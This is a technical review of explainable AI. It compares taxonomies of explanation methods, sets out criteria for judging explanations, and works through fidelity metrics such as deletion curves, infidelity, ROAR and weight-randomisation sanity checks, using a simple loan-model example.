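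McDermid and colleagues instead sort methods mainly by the kind of explanation they produce, which may be feature importance, a surrogate model or examples. This suits people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Neither approach is sufficient alone, because a method that alters inputs may return feature importance or a surrogate, and a surrogate may also come from the model's structure.

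Five of the papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach, which classifies each method along several separate dimensions. It gives a good overview of the field, and authors can add dimensions as needed. Its weakness is that the core dimensions are technical. A psychologist may care less about whether a method needs gradients than about whether its output resembles how people reason.

The remaining four papers mix these approaches in a single tree. The tree branches first by stage and then by applicability, and its lowest level has four classes: explanation by simplification (surrogates), feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey is the best-known example. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover so many methods, but warns readers to treat them with caution because the four classes overlap, even though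 they look mutually exclusive. Newcomers will find this warning hard to apply, as they are the readers least likely to notice the overlap.

### Where the taxonomies conflict

Speith also compared how the papers classify seven popular methods. Angelov and colleagues classify LIME as a surrogate model, Belle and Papantonis as an explanation by simplification, and McDermid and colleagues as a feature importance method. The first two are names for the same class. The third is a different class but is also correct, because the surrogate's coefficients are feature attributions. Schwalbe and Finzel call LIME a "corner case" for much the same reason.

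Two taxonomies classify Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by altering inputs and that Integrated Gradients works by using gradients. Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients with the methods that alter inputs, and DeepLIFT with those that use the model's structure. The taxonomies disagree because each method combines altered inputs with information from inside the network, but each taxonomy allows only one category per method. Integrated Gradients computes gradients at a series of altered inputs. DeepLIFT runs the network on a second, reference input, such as a white image, and compares each neuron's activation for the two inputs.

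The taxonomies disagree even more about counterfactual explanations and TCAV. Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local explanations in their overview but describe them in their section on simplification, while McDermid and colleagues class them as examples. Angelov and colleagues call TCAV a concept model, while Samek and Müller call it a meta-explanation, presumably because it combines the results for many photographs into one score.

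The taxonomies also disagree on the core dimensions. Vilone and Longo classify SHAP as global, while Schwalbe and Finzel classify it as local. Each SHAP value explains one prediction, so the basic method is local, although users can average the values over many cases to describe the whole model. The two papers also disagree about layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the input features by passing it back through the layers. Vilone and Longo list it as model-agnostic, which must be a mistake because the method needs access to the layers. They also list Koh and Liang's influence functions as model-agnostic, even though the formula requires gradients with respect to the model's parameters.

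A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction over a dataset changes as one feature varies, and an individual conditional expectation plot shows how the prediction for a single case changes. Schwalbe and Finzel correctly describe the first as global and the second as local in their text, but their summary table swaps the labels. Such errors are easy to make when classifying dozens of methods, and readers who consult only the table will not notice them.

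### Why they conflict

Apart from simple errors, most of the conflicts come from overlapping classes. The four classes at the bottom of the mixed taxonomies belong to different dimensions: "local" is a scope, "visual" is an output format, "feature relevance" is a result, and "simplification" is closer to a way of functioning. When LIME highlights the patches of a photograph that led to a label, it belongs in all four. Putting these classes on one level of a tree suggests that a method can belong to only one of them. Two of the mixed taxonomies also leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch, although gradient heatmaps are visual, local and model-specific.

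Ambiguous names make the problem worse. "Explanation by simplification" sounds like simplifying the black box itself, which some other methods do. "Transparent" is a common synonym for ante hoc, but Speith points out that it could also describe a deep network with published weights.

The same word can also refer to different dimensions. In the pathology taxonomy, "type" means model-agnostic or model-specific, while Popoola and Sheppard use "explanation type" for the result. In Sheh and Monteath (2018), *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, "scope" means whether an explanation justifies a particular decision or teaches the user about the model more generally. "Depth" means whether it covers only how the model uses its inputs or also how training produced the model. Sheh and Monteath themselves swap the two terms when they discuss legal compliance, listing the values of scope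 under depth and those of depth under scope.

Some classes don't describe properties of the methods themselves. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) sorts 105 studies into classic explainable AI, standard deep learning with a focus on explainability, and "more innovative" approaches. A method could stop belonging to the last class as newer methods appear.

Finally, a method's name may cover several procedures. A counterfactual search can use only the model's outputs, or it can also use gradients to search faster, so "counterfactual explanation" doesn't fit into a single applicability category. LIME produces a heatmap for a photograph and a list of weighted features for a loan application. Two authors can therefore classify the same method differently and both be right, because they are describing different versions of it.

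### Proposed remedies

Speith's main proposal is to give every dimension its own branch. The scheme keeps stage, applicability and scope, and adds functioning, result, output format, problem type and input data. A method can have several entries under many of these dimensions. LIME can then be classified as both a surrogate and a source of feature importance.

This solves the problem of overlap, but people can still disagree about the classes within a dimension. Speith puts the result of a counterfactual explanation under feature relevance, while earlier taxonomies had given two other answers. It doesn't fit very well, since the counterfactual for the baseline applicant in the loan model changes all three features and doesn't show which matters most. Speith also puts TCAV in this class and suggests separating the two with subclasses, one for features the model already has and one for concepts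 the user defines.

A taxonomy is also of little practical use until somebody has classified many methods with it, so Speith proposes a searchable database. Sokol and Flach had taken a step in this direction with fact sheets that describe a method by more than 30 attributes. These are useful for comparing two or three methods in detail, but so many attributes are hard to keep track of across a whole field.

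Speith's third proposal is a decision tree, which people use to choose a method by answering one question at a time. The first question might be whether the system already exists or the developer can still build an explainable one. Arya and colleagues had already built a taxonomy from such questions, in which no question appears twice. Speith would allow repeats, so that different sequences of questions can lead to the same method, and suggests separate trees for different fields. A tree for a field where lives are at stake, for example, might exclude some methods.

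Schwalbe and Finzel instead merged existing taxonomies. They reviewed more than 50 surveys and matched up the synonyms. For example, other authors call applicability "portability", "translucency" or "transferability", and "pedagogical" can mean model-agnostic. Schwalbe and Finzel arranged the merged taxonomy in the order a developer would work, from defining the problem to choosing a method and measuring its quality.

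The merged taxonomy also includes the *object* of an explanation, which Speith's scheme lacks. LIME explains how a model processes an input, TCAV explains how the model represents concepts internally, and influence functions explain the effect of training examples. Classifying by object separates TCAV from counterfactuals better than "feature relevance" does. Merging taxonomies cannot settle how to classify a particular method, because that still depends on someone reading the original paper and recording its properties correctly.

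*XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 survey articles, concludes that the field is too broad for any single taxonomy to be useful. The review instead follows the steps of software development, from analysing requirements to deployment.

### Starting from the user's needs

Another option is to start with the people who need the explanation. Speith reports that Langer and colleagues link the technical dimensions to the interests of different groups. Someone affected by a decision probably wants a local explanation, while a regulator who wants to reduce discrimination in general has less use for one. A developer may prefer model-specific methods because they reveal more of the model's internals. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly recommends global methods for developers and validators, and local ones for a system's operators and the people it makes decisions about. These are reasonable starting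 points, but an applicant who suspects discrimination also needs to know how the model treats other people.

Sheh and Monteath match explanations to applications. If a service robot takes a surprising route, they argue, its user may be satisfied with any plausible account that fits the robot's behaviour. An accident investigator needs the true reason, and may also need to know how the model came to work that way. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a heatmap shows which part of the image caused the error, but the training data may show where else the system will make the same mistake. Sheh and Monteath complained in 2018 that most of the literature ignored explanations that trace a model's behaviour to its training.

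### Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026

Recent taxonomies mostly keep the shared dimensions and adapt them to one field or one kind of model. Popoola and Sheppard use scope, applicability, result and stage, and the pathology paper uses three of these. The conceptual approach therefore seems to be prevailing on the core dimensions.

The taxonomies agree less about the rest. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith's warning about misleading names. It presents its taxonomy as a graph that readers can navigate according to their needs, and notes which users each approach suits. Yet it groups Anchors, which returns a rule, with prototypes and influential training examples, whereas Vilone and Longo put Anchors with the rule-based methods.

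Other papers add new distinctions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) uses a scheme by Ali and colleagues that has a class for methods that explain the data, in addition to glass-box models and post-hoc methods. Of the reviewed papers, 20 used methods that explain the data, nearly as many as the 23 that used the model itself as the explanation, while 51 used post-hoc methods.

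For language models, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the model they explain. Encoder-only models process a whole text at once, decoder-only models generate text piece by piece, and encoder-decoder models do one and then the other. The distinction is useful because the methods differ. For example, work on encoder-only models analyses internal representations, while work on decoder-only models often prompts the model to reveal its reasoning.

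*Beyond Technocratic XAI* separates behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic ones, which look for the internal structures that produce the behaviour. It says that behavioural methods are often called "post-hoc". The label can be confusing, because a mechanistic analysis of a trained model is also post hoc in the usual sense.

### Seven methods compared

The following table classifies seven methods on all seven dimensions. "Extracted tree" is Bastani and colleagues' global surrogate, and "glass-box tree" is a small decision tree that makes the decisions itself.

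| Method | Stage | Applicability | Scope | Functioning | Result | Usual format | Problem type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post hoc | Agnostic | Local | Alters inputs, fits a surrogate | Surrogate, feature importance | Numbers or heatmap | Both |
| Kernel SHAP | Post hoc | Agnostic | Local | Alters inputs, fits a surrogate | Feature importance | Numbers or chart | Both |
| Integrated Gradients | Post hoc | Specific | Local | Alters inputs, reads gradients | Feature importance | Numbers or heatmap | Both |
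| Counterfactuals | Post hoc | Depends on the search | Local | Searches for a nearby input | Example | Text or table | Both |
| TCAV | Post hoc | Specific | Global | Reads activations and gradients | Concept importance | Number | Classification |
| Extracted tree | Post hoc | Agnostic | Global | Generates inputs, fits a surrogate | Surrogate | Rules | Both |
| Glass-box tree | Ante hoc | Specific | Both | Is the model | The model | Rules | Both |

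Readers can use the table to rule out methods. For example, a lender that can only submit cases to a supplier's secret model cannot use Integrated Gradients or TCAV, and an auditor who wants an overview of the whole model should not start with LIME.

But the table doesn't show whether an explanation is correct. The trees in the last two rows could be identical. If the lender makes its decisions with the tree, the tree describes them perfectly, but if the lender uses a black box, the tree may be wrong about some applicants. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have received. Even a program that ignored the model and gave each feature a random number would be classified as a post-hoc, model-agnostic and local method for feature importance.

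Speith suggests adding fidelity as a dimension, and expects model-specific methods to have higher fidelity because they use the model's internals. But using the internals does not always make a difference. Integrated Gradients uses them on the loan model and gives the same attributions as Kernel SHAP, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A method's fidelity also varies between models. If a lender used the formula 10 + 40A + 30B, LIME would reproduce every score, but with equal weights it gets every score of the loan model wrong by 10 points. Fidelity therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

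## What can an explanation be judged on?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be too long to read or useless to the person who receives it. Researchers therefore judge explanations on properties besides fidelity. Software can score some of these, but others have to be tested with people.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

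**Application-grounded evaluation** tests an explanation on real users doing their real work. Stumpf, Teso and Daly outline such a study in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl. Nurses choose which patient should get the one free bed in an intensive care unit, then see an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency and may change their minds. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees counterfactual explanations, and another sees the ranking with feature attributions. Because the system is right 80% of the time, the researchers can measure how often each group picks the right patient and how often it follows the system when it is wrong. This kind of study tests usefulness more directly than any other, but it takes up the time of scarce professionals and needs realistic patient records, and the result may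 not hold for a different job.

**Human-grounded evaluation** uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation, which is called forward simulation. Suppose they learn that the successful loan applicant started from a baseline of 10 and gained 20 points for steady income, 30 for low debt and 20 for no missed payments. They then have to predict the decision for someone with a steady income, low debt and a missed payment. A participant who adds up the points gets 60 and predicts a loan, but the model gives this person 40. Forward simulation can thus reveal when Shapley values that are correct for one applicant mislead people about another.

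Studies with lay people can be cheap, but lay participants are not the intended users of the explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, paid online participants £2.75 each for a task with a median time of 15 minutes, about £460 in total for the 167 people in the analysis.

**Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a calculated score as a proxy for an explanation's quality. For example, researchers might count the questions in a decision tree to estimate how easy it is to read. This requires no participants and little more than computing time, so they can score thousands of explanations.

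Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property being tested. Scores on the proxy should also reflect performance in real use. They also accept proxies when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical, but in those cases nobody knows whether the proxy can replace such experiments.

Higher fidelity does not always help people predict a model's output, according to an experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people graphs of time series that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, and highlighted the stretch that had supposedly decided each classification. They had built the data themselves, so they could set the overlap between the highlighting and the truly decisive stretch at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice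 rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 further classifications. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. A method that gains a few points on a fidelity metric may therefore make no difference to its users.

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven automatic metrics for counterfactuals with people's ratings of 85 examples. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining the metrics did not reliably help. The study could reliably detect only large correlations. Participants rated how understandable and satisfying they found the explanations, but the study did not test their understanding. It is therefore good evidence that these metrics cannot replace people's opinions, but weaker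 evidence about usefulness.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking a particular explanation's fidelity before running a user study. This is compatible with Doshi-Velez and Kim's order, which may seem to be the reverse, because their recommendation is about validating the metric.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing it looks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a system that learns to generate text explanations from ones people wrote. Its explanations may sound human, but they are not guaranteed to match how the system reached its decision. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when fidelity has legal consequences.

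People who choose the explanation they like best are judging plausibility. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best heatmaps for photographs of animals. For some animals, their choices correlated strongly with the features they expected to matter, such as a zebra's stripes. Their choices don't show whether the network used the stripes.

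Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it looks reasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

The photograph labelled "bird", the example that Dembinsky and colleagues use, shows what can go wrong. The network may rely on the bird (sound) or on the background (flawed), and the heatmap may be faithful or unfaithful, which gives four cases:

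- **Sound network, faithful heatmap.** The heatmap marks the bird. The viewer trusts both the network and the heatmap, and is right.
- **Flawed network, unfaithful heatmap.** The heatmap marks the bird anyway. The viewer trusts both and is wrong about both.
- **Flawed network, faithful heatmap.** The heatmap marks the background. A viewer who dismisses it as a bad explanation ignores a correct warning.
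- **Sound network, unfaithful heatmap.** The heatmap again marks the background. A viewer who believes it loses trust in a good network.

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, judging by eye leads to the right conclusion only when the network and the heatmap are both sound. A viewer may still guess correctly which one is at fault when a heatmap looks odd, but always blaming the same one will lead to mistakes. The case where both are faulty is probably the most dangerous, because nothing looks odd enough to make anyone check. For example, a lender whose model relied on postcodes could send letters that mentioned only income and debt, and applicants would have no reason to doubt them.

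Researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be a goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that it is an incentive of whoever is explaining, not a property of the explanation, and that pursuing it is an ethical issue. Dembinsky and colleagues include it in their list of desired properties because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret, but they give fidelity priority. The objection seems right about any metric that rewards plausibility alone, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should look wrong and would therefore score badly.

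*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility in explanations that language models wrote. However, the sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the plausibility.

### Twelve properties or seven

Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call "Co-12" because all the names begin with "co". The first six in the table below concern the explanation's content, the next three its presentation, and the last three its user. Dembinsky and colleagues compared this list with several others and reduced them to seven properties that software can at least approximate.

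| Co-12 property | A good explanation… | Counterpart among the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | is true of the model | Fidelity |
| Completeness | covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible | Fidelity |
| Consistency | is the same each time for the same input | Consistency |
| Continuity | changes little when the input changes little | Continuity |
| Contrastivity | shows why the model gave this output and not another | Plausibility |
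| Covariate complexity | uses features that mean something to people, combined simply | Parsimony |
| Compactness | is short | Parsimony |
| Composition | has a clear format and structure | None |
| Confidence | states how certain the output or the explanation is | None |
| Context | suits the user's needs and expertise | None |
| Coherence | agrees with what people already know | Plausibility |
| Controllability | lets the user correct it or interact with it | None |
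| None | is available for every case | Coverage |
| None | is quick to compute and works for many models | Efficiency |

An explanation can be complete about a model's outputs, its reasoning, or both. The three-question surrogate tree for the loan decisions is complete only about the outputs, because it leaves out the points. Nauta and colleagues note that a glass-box model is complete about the reasoning by definition.

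Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness because an explanation that omits important features misrepresents the model even if everything in it is true. They leave out composition and controllability because these concern how an explanation is presented, and context because it depends too much on the individual user. They regard a confidence score as additional information that would itself need evaluating.

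The lists also differ on consistency. Nauta and colleagues say that two models with identical outputs should get the same explanation, at least from methods that use only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require different models to have similar explanations, because the models may reach the same predictions by different reasoning.

Stumpf and colleagues add criteria for how an explanation affects the user afterwards, which neither list covers, including whether people rely on the system appropriately and how well they perform with its help. They also separate actual from perceived understanding, since people who overestimate how well they understand a system may use it too much. Researchers are far from agreeing on which properties to use. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

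### The metrics available

Dembinsky and colleagues also reviewed the metrics proposed for evaluating explanations without people. They began with a database search for surveys and followed the references back to the original proposals, because new metrics usually appear inside papers about new explanation methods and are hard to find by keyword. They reviewed 1,459 papers, assessed 866 in full and included 362, whose metrics they sorted into 41 groups.

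They also classify each group by how much it depends on the model and the data, on five levels. The loan model can illustrate all of them:

| Level | What the metric needs | Example for the loan model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Only the explanation and the input | Count the features in the explanation | 13 |
| II | The model's outputs or internal values | Compare a surrogate's scores with the model's | 13 |
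| III | Altered inputs | Remove low debt and check that the score falls by 30 | 7 |
| IV | An altered model | Change the 40 in the formula to 0 and check that the attributions change | 6 |
| V | Special data or a special model with a known answer | Compare the explanation with the formula | 2 |

Levels I to III can assess a particular explanation in the system where people use it. Levels IV and V are better for testing an explanation method in general, but a lender that can only submit cases to a supplier's model couldn't alter the model for such tests. Anyone can count the features in an explanation, but a correct list of three features gets the same score as an invented one.

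Fidelity gets the most attention, with 18 groups measuring it directly and 3 partly. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have 2 each, and efficiency has 1. These numbers don't show how well researchers can measure each property. Speed is easy to time, whereas there are many fidelity metrics partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure fidelity.

The groups also cover different kinds of explanation unevenly. Researchers can apply 25 of them to feature attributions, but the review found reports of only 2 being used with text explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted to text. Their database search ended in January 2025, so the review may not include some newer metrics for language models.

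A more basic problem is that few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. The equally weighted LIME surrogate, for example, gets every score of the loan model wrong by 10 points but every decision right, and there is no agreed standard for whether that is acceptable. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with random or naive ones. This can show that a method is better than those baselines, but not that it is good enough for a loan decision. They also warn about methods that optimise a metric while generating the explanation. A counterfactual search that minimises the distance from the original input will score well on distance, so the score is poor evidence of quality.

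### When the properties conflict

An explanation usually cannot be both as short and as complete as possible. Suppose the lender tells the successful applicant only that low debt added 30 points. This is true and brief, but it omits 40 of the 70 points above the baseline. The lender could complete the explanation by adding that steady income and a clean payment record together brought the other 40. That takes only one more sentence, but a complete account of a model with more than 130 factors, like COMPAS, might be too long for anyone to read. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a heatmap that highlights an entire photograph. It leaves nothing out, but it doesn't show which part mattered.

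Someone therefore has to decide which properties matter most. Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first, followed by consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and treat coverage and efficiency as a bonus, though they accept that the order may change with the application. Stumpf and colleagues choose the criteria to suit the application. For an auditor, they recommend actual understanding, fidelity, stability (their term for continuity) and coverage, and consider reliance on the system irrelevant. They also include the auditor's self-reported trust, which is an odd criterion because a good explanation of an unfair system should reduce trust.

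Stefanowski describes a way to choose among counterfactuals without asking users to rank the criteria. Several methods each propose counterfactuals, and software discards a counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If too many remain, the software picks the one closest to an imaginary counterfactual with the best score on every criterion. The developer still has to choose which criteria to include and how to measure closeness.

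## How is fidelity measured?

Fidelity is hard to measure because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test things that should be true if an explanation is correct. A surrogate's outputs should match the model's, removing the features that supposedly determined the model's output should change that output, and altering the model should change the explanation. Some researchers also build data or models for which they already know the correct explanation.

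### Comparing a surrogate with the model

The obvious test of a surrogate is to run it and the model on the same inputs. A common score for the match is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ [f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ [f(z) − m]²

where f(z) is the model's output for input z, g(z) is the surrogate's, and m is the model's average output. A surrogate that always matches the model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

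The equally weighted surrogate for the loan model misses every score by 10 points (it gives the successful applicant 70 instead of 80), so its average squared error is 100. The loan model's scores have a variance of 525, so R² is 1 − 100/525, or 0.81. Testing the surrogate only on the successful applicant and the three people who lack one feature produces errors of the same size, but the scores vary less, so R² falls to 0.63. An R² value therefore means little unless the researcher specifies which inputs were used in the test.

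Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a larger gap between overall and close-range fidelity with a neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a surrogate around each, and compared it with the network on 4,500 new points scattered around the same point. On a scale that works like R-squared, the surrogates averaged 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the points they were meant to explain. Only about 4% of points scattered this way land that close, so they hardly affect the overall score.

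The test also assumes that the inputs could exist. Burger generated variants of US census records by adding random noise to people's age, education, working hours, and capital gains and losses. About 73% of the variants were physically impossible. Zero is a common value for gains and losses, so noise easily makes them negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between the features did no better.

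A surrogate with a good score may still give the wrong reasons. When Burger changed how the software sampled its variants, the surrogates' weights changed without a comparable change in how well the surrogates matched the model. Surrogates with different weights can therefore score about equally well, so a lender can't use the score to decide which weights to believe.

### Deleting the top features

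A feature attribution produces no outputs to compare with the model's, so researchers usually test it by removing features. To draw a deletion curve, they remove the highest-ranked feature, then the next, and record the output each time. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve:

area = (1/d) × Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2

where d is the number of features, sₖ is the output after k deletions, and the sum runs from k = 1 to d. Lower is better. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so there a larger area is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising both.

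For the successful loan applicant, Shapley values rank low debt (B) first, with steady income (A) and no missed payments (C) tied behind it. Deleting B, A and C in turn takes the score from 80 to 50, 10 and 10, which gives an area of 35. Removal values rank A and C ahead of B. Deleting A, C and B in turn takes the score from 80 to 40, 40 and 10, which gives an area of about 41.7. The Shapley ranking therefore does better on deletion, where its area is smaller, and also on insertion, where its area is larger (41.7 to 35).

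Neither ranking gets the best possible deletion score. Deleting A, then B, then C gives an area of about 31.7, so an explanation that ranked steady income (A) first and a clean payment record (C) last would score better than both methods, even though the formula treats those two features identically. Once one of them is deleted, the other adds nothing to the output, so deleting B next lowers the output sooner. A good deletion score shows that an order lowers the output quickly, which is not quite what either method is designed to measure.

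Two related scores consider the top k features together. **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the output when those features are missing, so higher is better. **Sufficiency** is the fall when only those features remain, so lower is better. On the loan model they give:

| Ranking | Top features | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | B | 30 | 40 |
| Removal | A | 40 | 70 |
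| Shapley | B and A | 70 | 40 |
| Removal | A and C | 40 | 30 |

When only the top feature is tested, the removal ranking scores better on comprehensiveness and the Shapley ranking scores better on sufficiency. When the top two are tested, both results reverse. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can know the right number of features to remove without knowing the right explanation. The paper also describes a version of these scores that counts changed decisions instead of measuring the fall in the output. That version can't separate the two rankings here, because an applicant who lacks any of the three features scores below 60.

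According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, results for photographs also depend on the size of the pieces the software removes, what it replaces them with, and whether it tracks the model's confidence in its predicted label or in the correct one.

### Predicting random changes

Deletion curves use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the size of the attributions, by treating them as predictions of how much the output will change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), by Yeh and colleagues, introduced the measure, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

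infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here φ is the list of attributions, x is the input, and I is a random change that the software subtracts from x. The term φ·I is the fall in the output that the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the actual fall. E is the average over many random changes. A lower score means the attributions match the model's behaviour more closely.

Suppose each change removes one of the applicant's three features. The removal values predict every fall exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values predict a fall of 20 for A and for C, but the true fall is 40 for each, so their infidelity is about 267. If the change is instead equally likely to remove any set of features, from none to all three, infidelity is 200 for the Shapley values and 400 for the removal values, because the removal values count the shared 40 points twice whenever A and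 C are both removed. If the change always removes all three features, any attributions that add up to 70 have an infidelity of 0, even 70 for steady income and 0 for the other two.

The test therefore assumes that the chosen changes suit the purpose of the explanation. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of random changes. They present this as unifying the methods, but it also means that a researcher can determine which method scores best by choosing the changes. They also report that the measure agreed with human evaluation in a setting where the right explanation was known.

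### Why removal produces unnatural inputs

For the loan model, removing a feature means setting it to 0, and all eight combinations of features could describe real applicants. With photographs, software often removes pixels by painting them black or grey. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on animals with painted-over patches, so its output on such pictures may be unreliable. If its confidence drops, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the patch itself.

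Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It labelled 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. Zheng and colleagues found that simple removal scores sometimes rate completely random explanations above ones that match the known answer.

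### Removing and retraining

The solution Hooker and colleagues proposed is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The explanation method ranks the pixels of every photograph in the training and test sets. The software replaces the top-ranked share, t, with the average colour, and the researchers train a new network from scratch on the result. The score is

ROAR(t) = accuracy of the network trained on the altered photographs, tested on altered photographs

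and a lower accuracy means that the method found more of the informative pixels.

Retraining the model after removing features was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative features first. With retraining, accuracy under the same ranking held steady until 75% of the features had been removed, leaving only the four informative ones.

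The main experiment covered 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs. At each of five levels of removal, they trained five networks and averaged the results. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet, some of the accuracies were:

| Pixels removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| By an edge detector | 65.94% |
| By gradient | 66.75% |
| By Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
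| By Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| By VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41% |

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network. VarGrad adds random noise to the photograph several times and measures how much each pixel's attribution varies. VarGrad did very well, but the three standard methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues say that this held at every level of removal, but their figures contain an exception. When 10% of the pixels were removed from a collection of bird photographs, accuracy fell to 58.47% with Guided Backprop and to 60.11% with random choice.

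Retraining deals with the unfamiliar pictures, but the explanations describe the original network, not the new one. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. The difference matters when features are redundant. If the lender's records include an unused copy of the low-debt column, an explanation that gives the copy no points is right about the formula. But a new model trained without the original column can use the copy and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

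*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues to the label. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole.

Blurring a heatmap may remove noise but can't add information about the network, so it seems to improve ROAR scores for the wrong reasons. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. This fits an earlier result from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. When pixels were removed according to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. The paper's own method did much better but came slightly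 behind GradCAM, which produces smoother maps. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap.

### Later repairs

A later test called ROAD avoids retraining by filling in the removed pixels with values meant to keep the image close to the training data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAD.

Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise called F-Fidelity. They make one copy of the model and train it a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed proportion. Because the gaps don't depend on any explanation, they can't leak information about one to the model, and the researchers can use the same copy to test every method. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, never more than the fixed proportion. It also removes random selections of the low-ranked features, which should make little difference.

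To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made working explanation methods gradually worse with random changes, so that they knew the correct order of quality. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier scores did on images, text and time series. This is good evidence that it can detect added noise, but weaker evidence that it can rank different kinds of method. The copy also still differs from the original model, although it should be closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

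Developers can avoid the copy by preparing the model itself during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of valid changes within a stated tolerance. Hiding words is valid only if the model saw text with hidden words during training. The condition is sensible, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't impose it.

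### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, left the input alone and altered the model. If a network loses everything it has learned and its heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't have been describing what it learned. The quantity of interest is

similarity of E(x; trained weights) and E(x; random weights)

where E is the explanation for input x. A method passes if the similarity is low.

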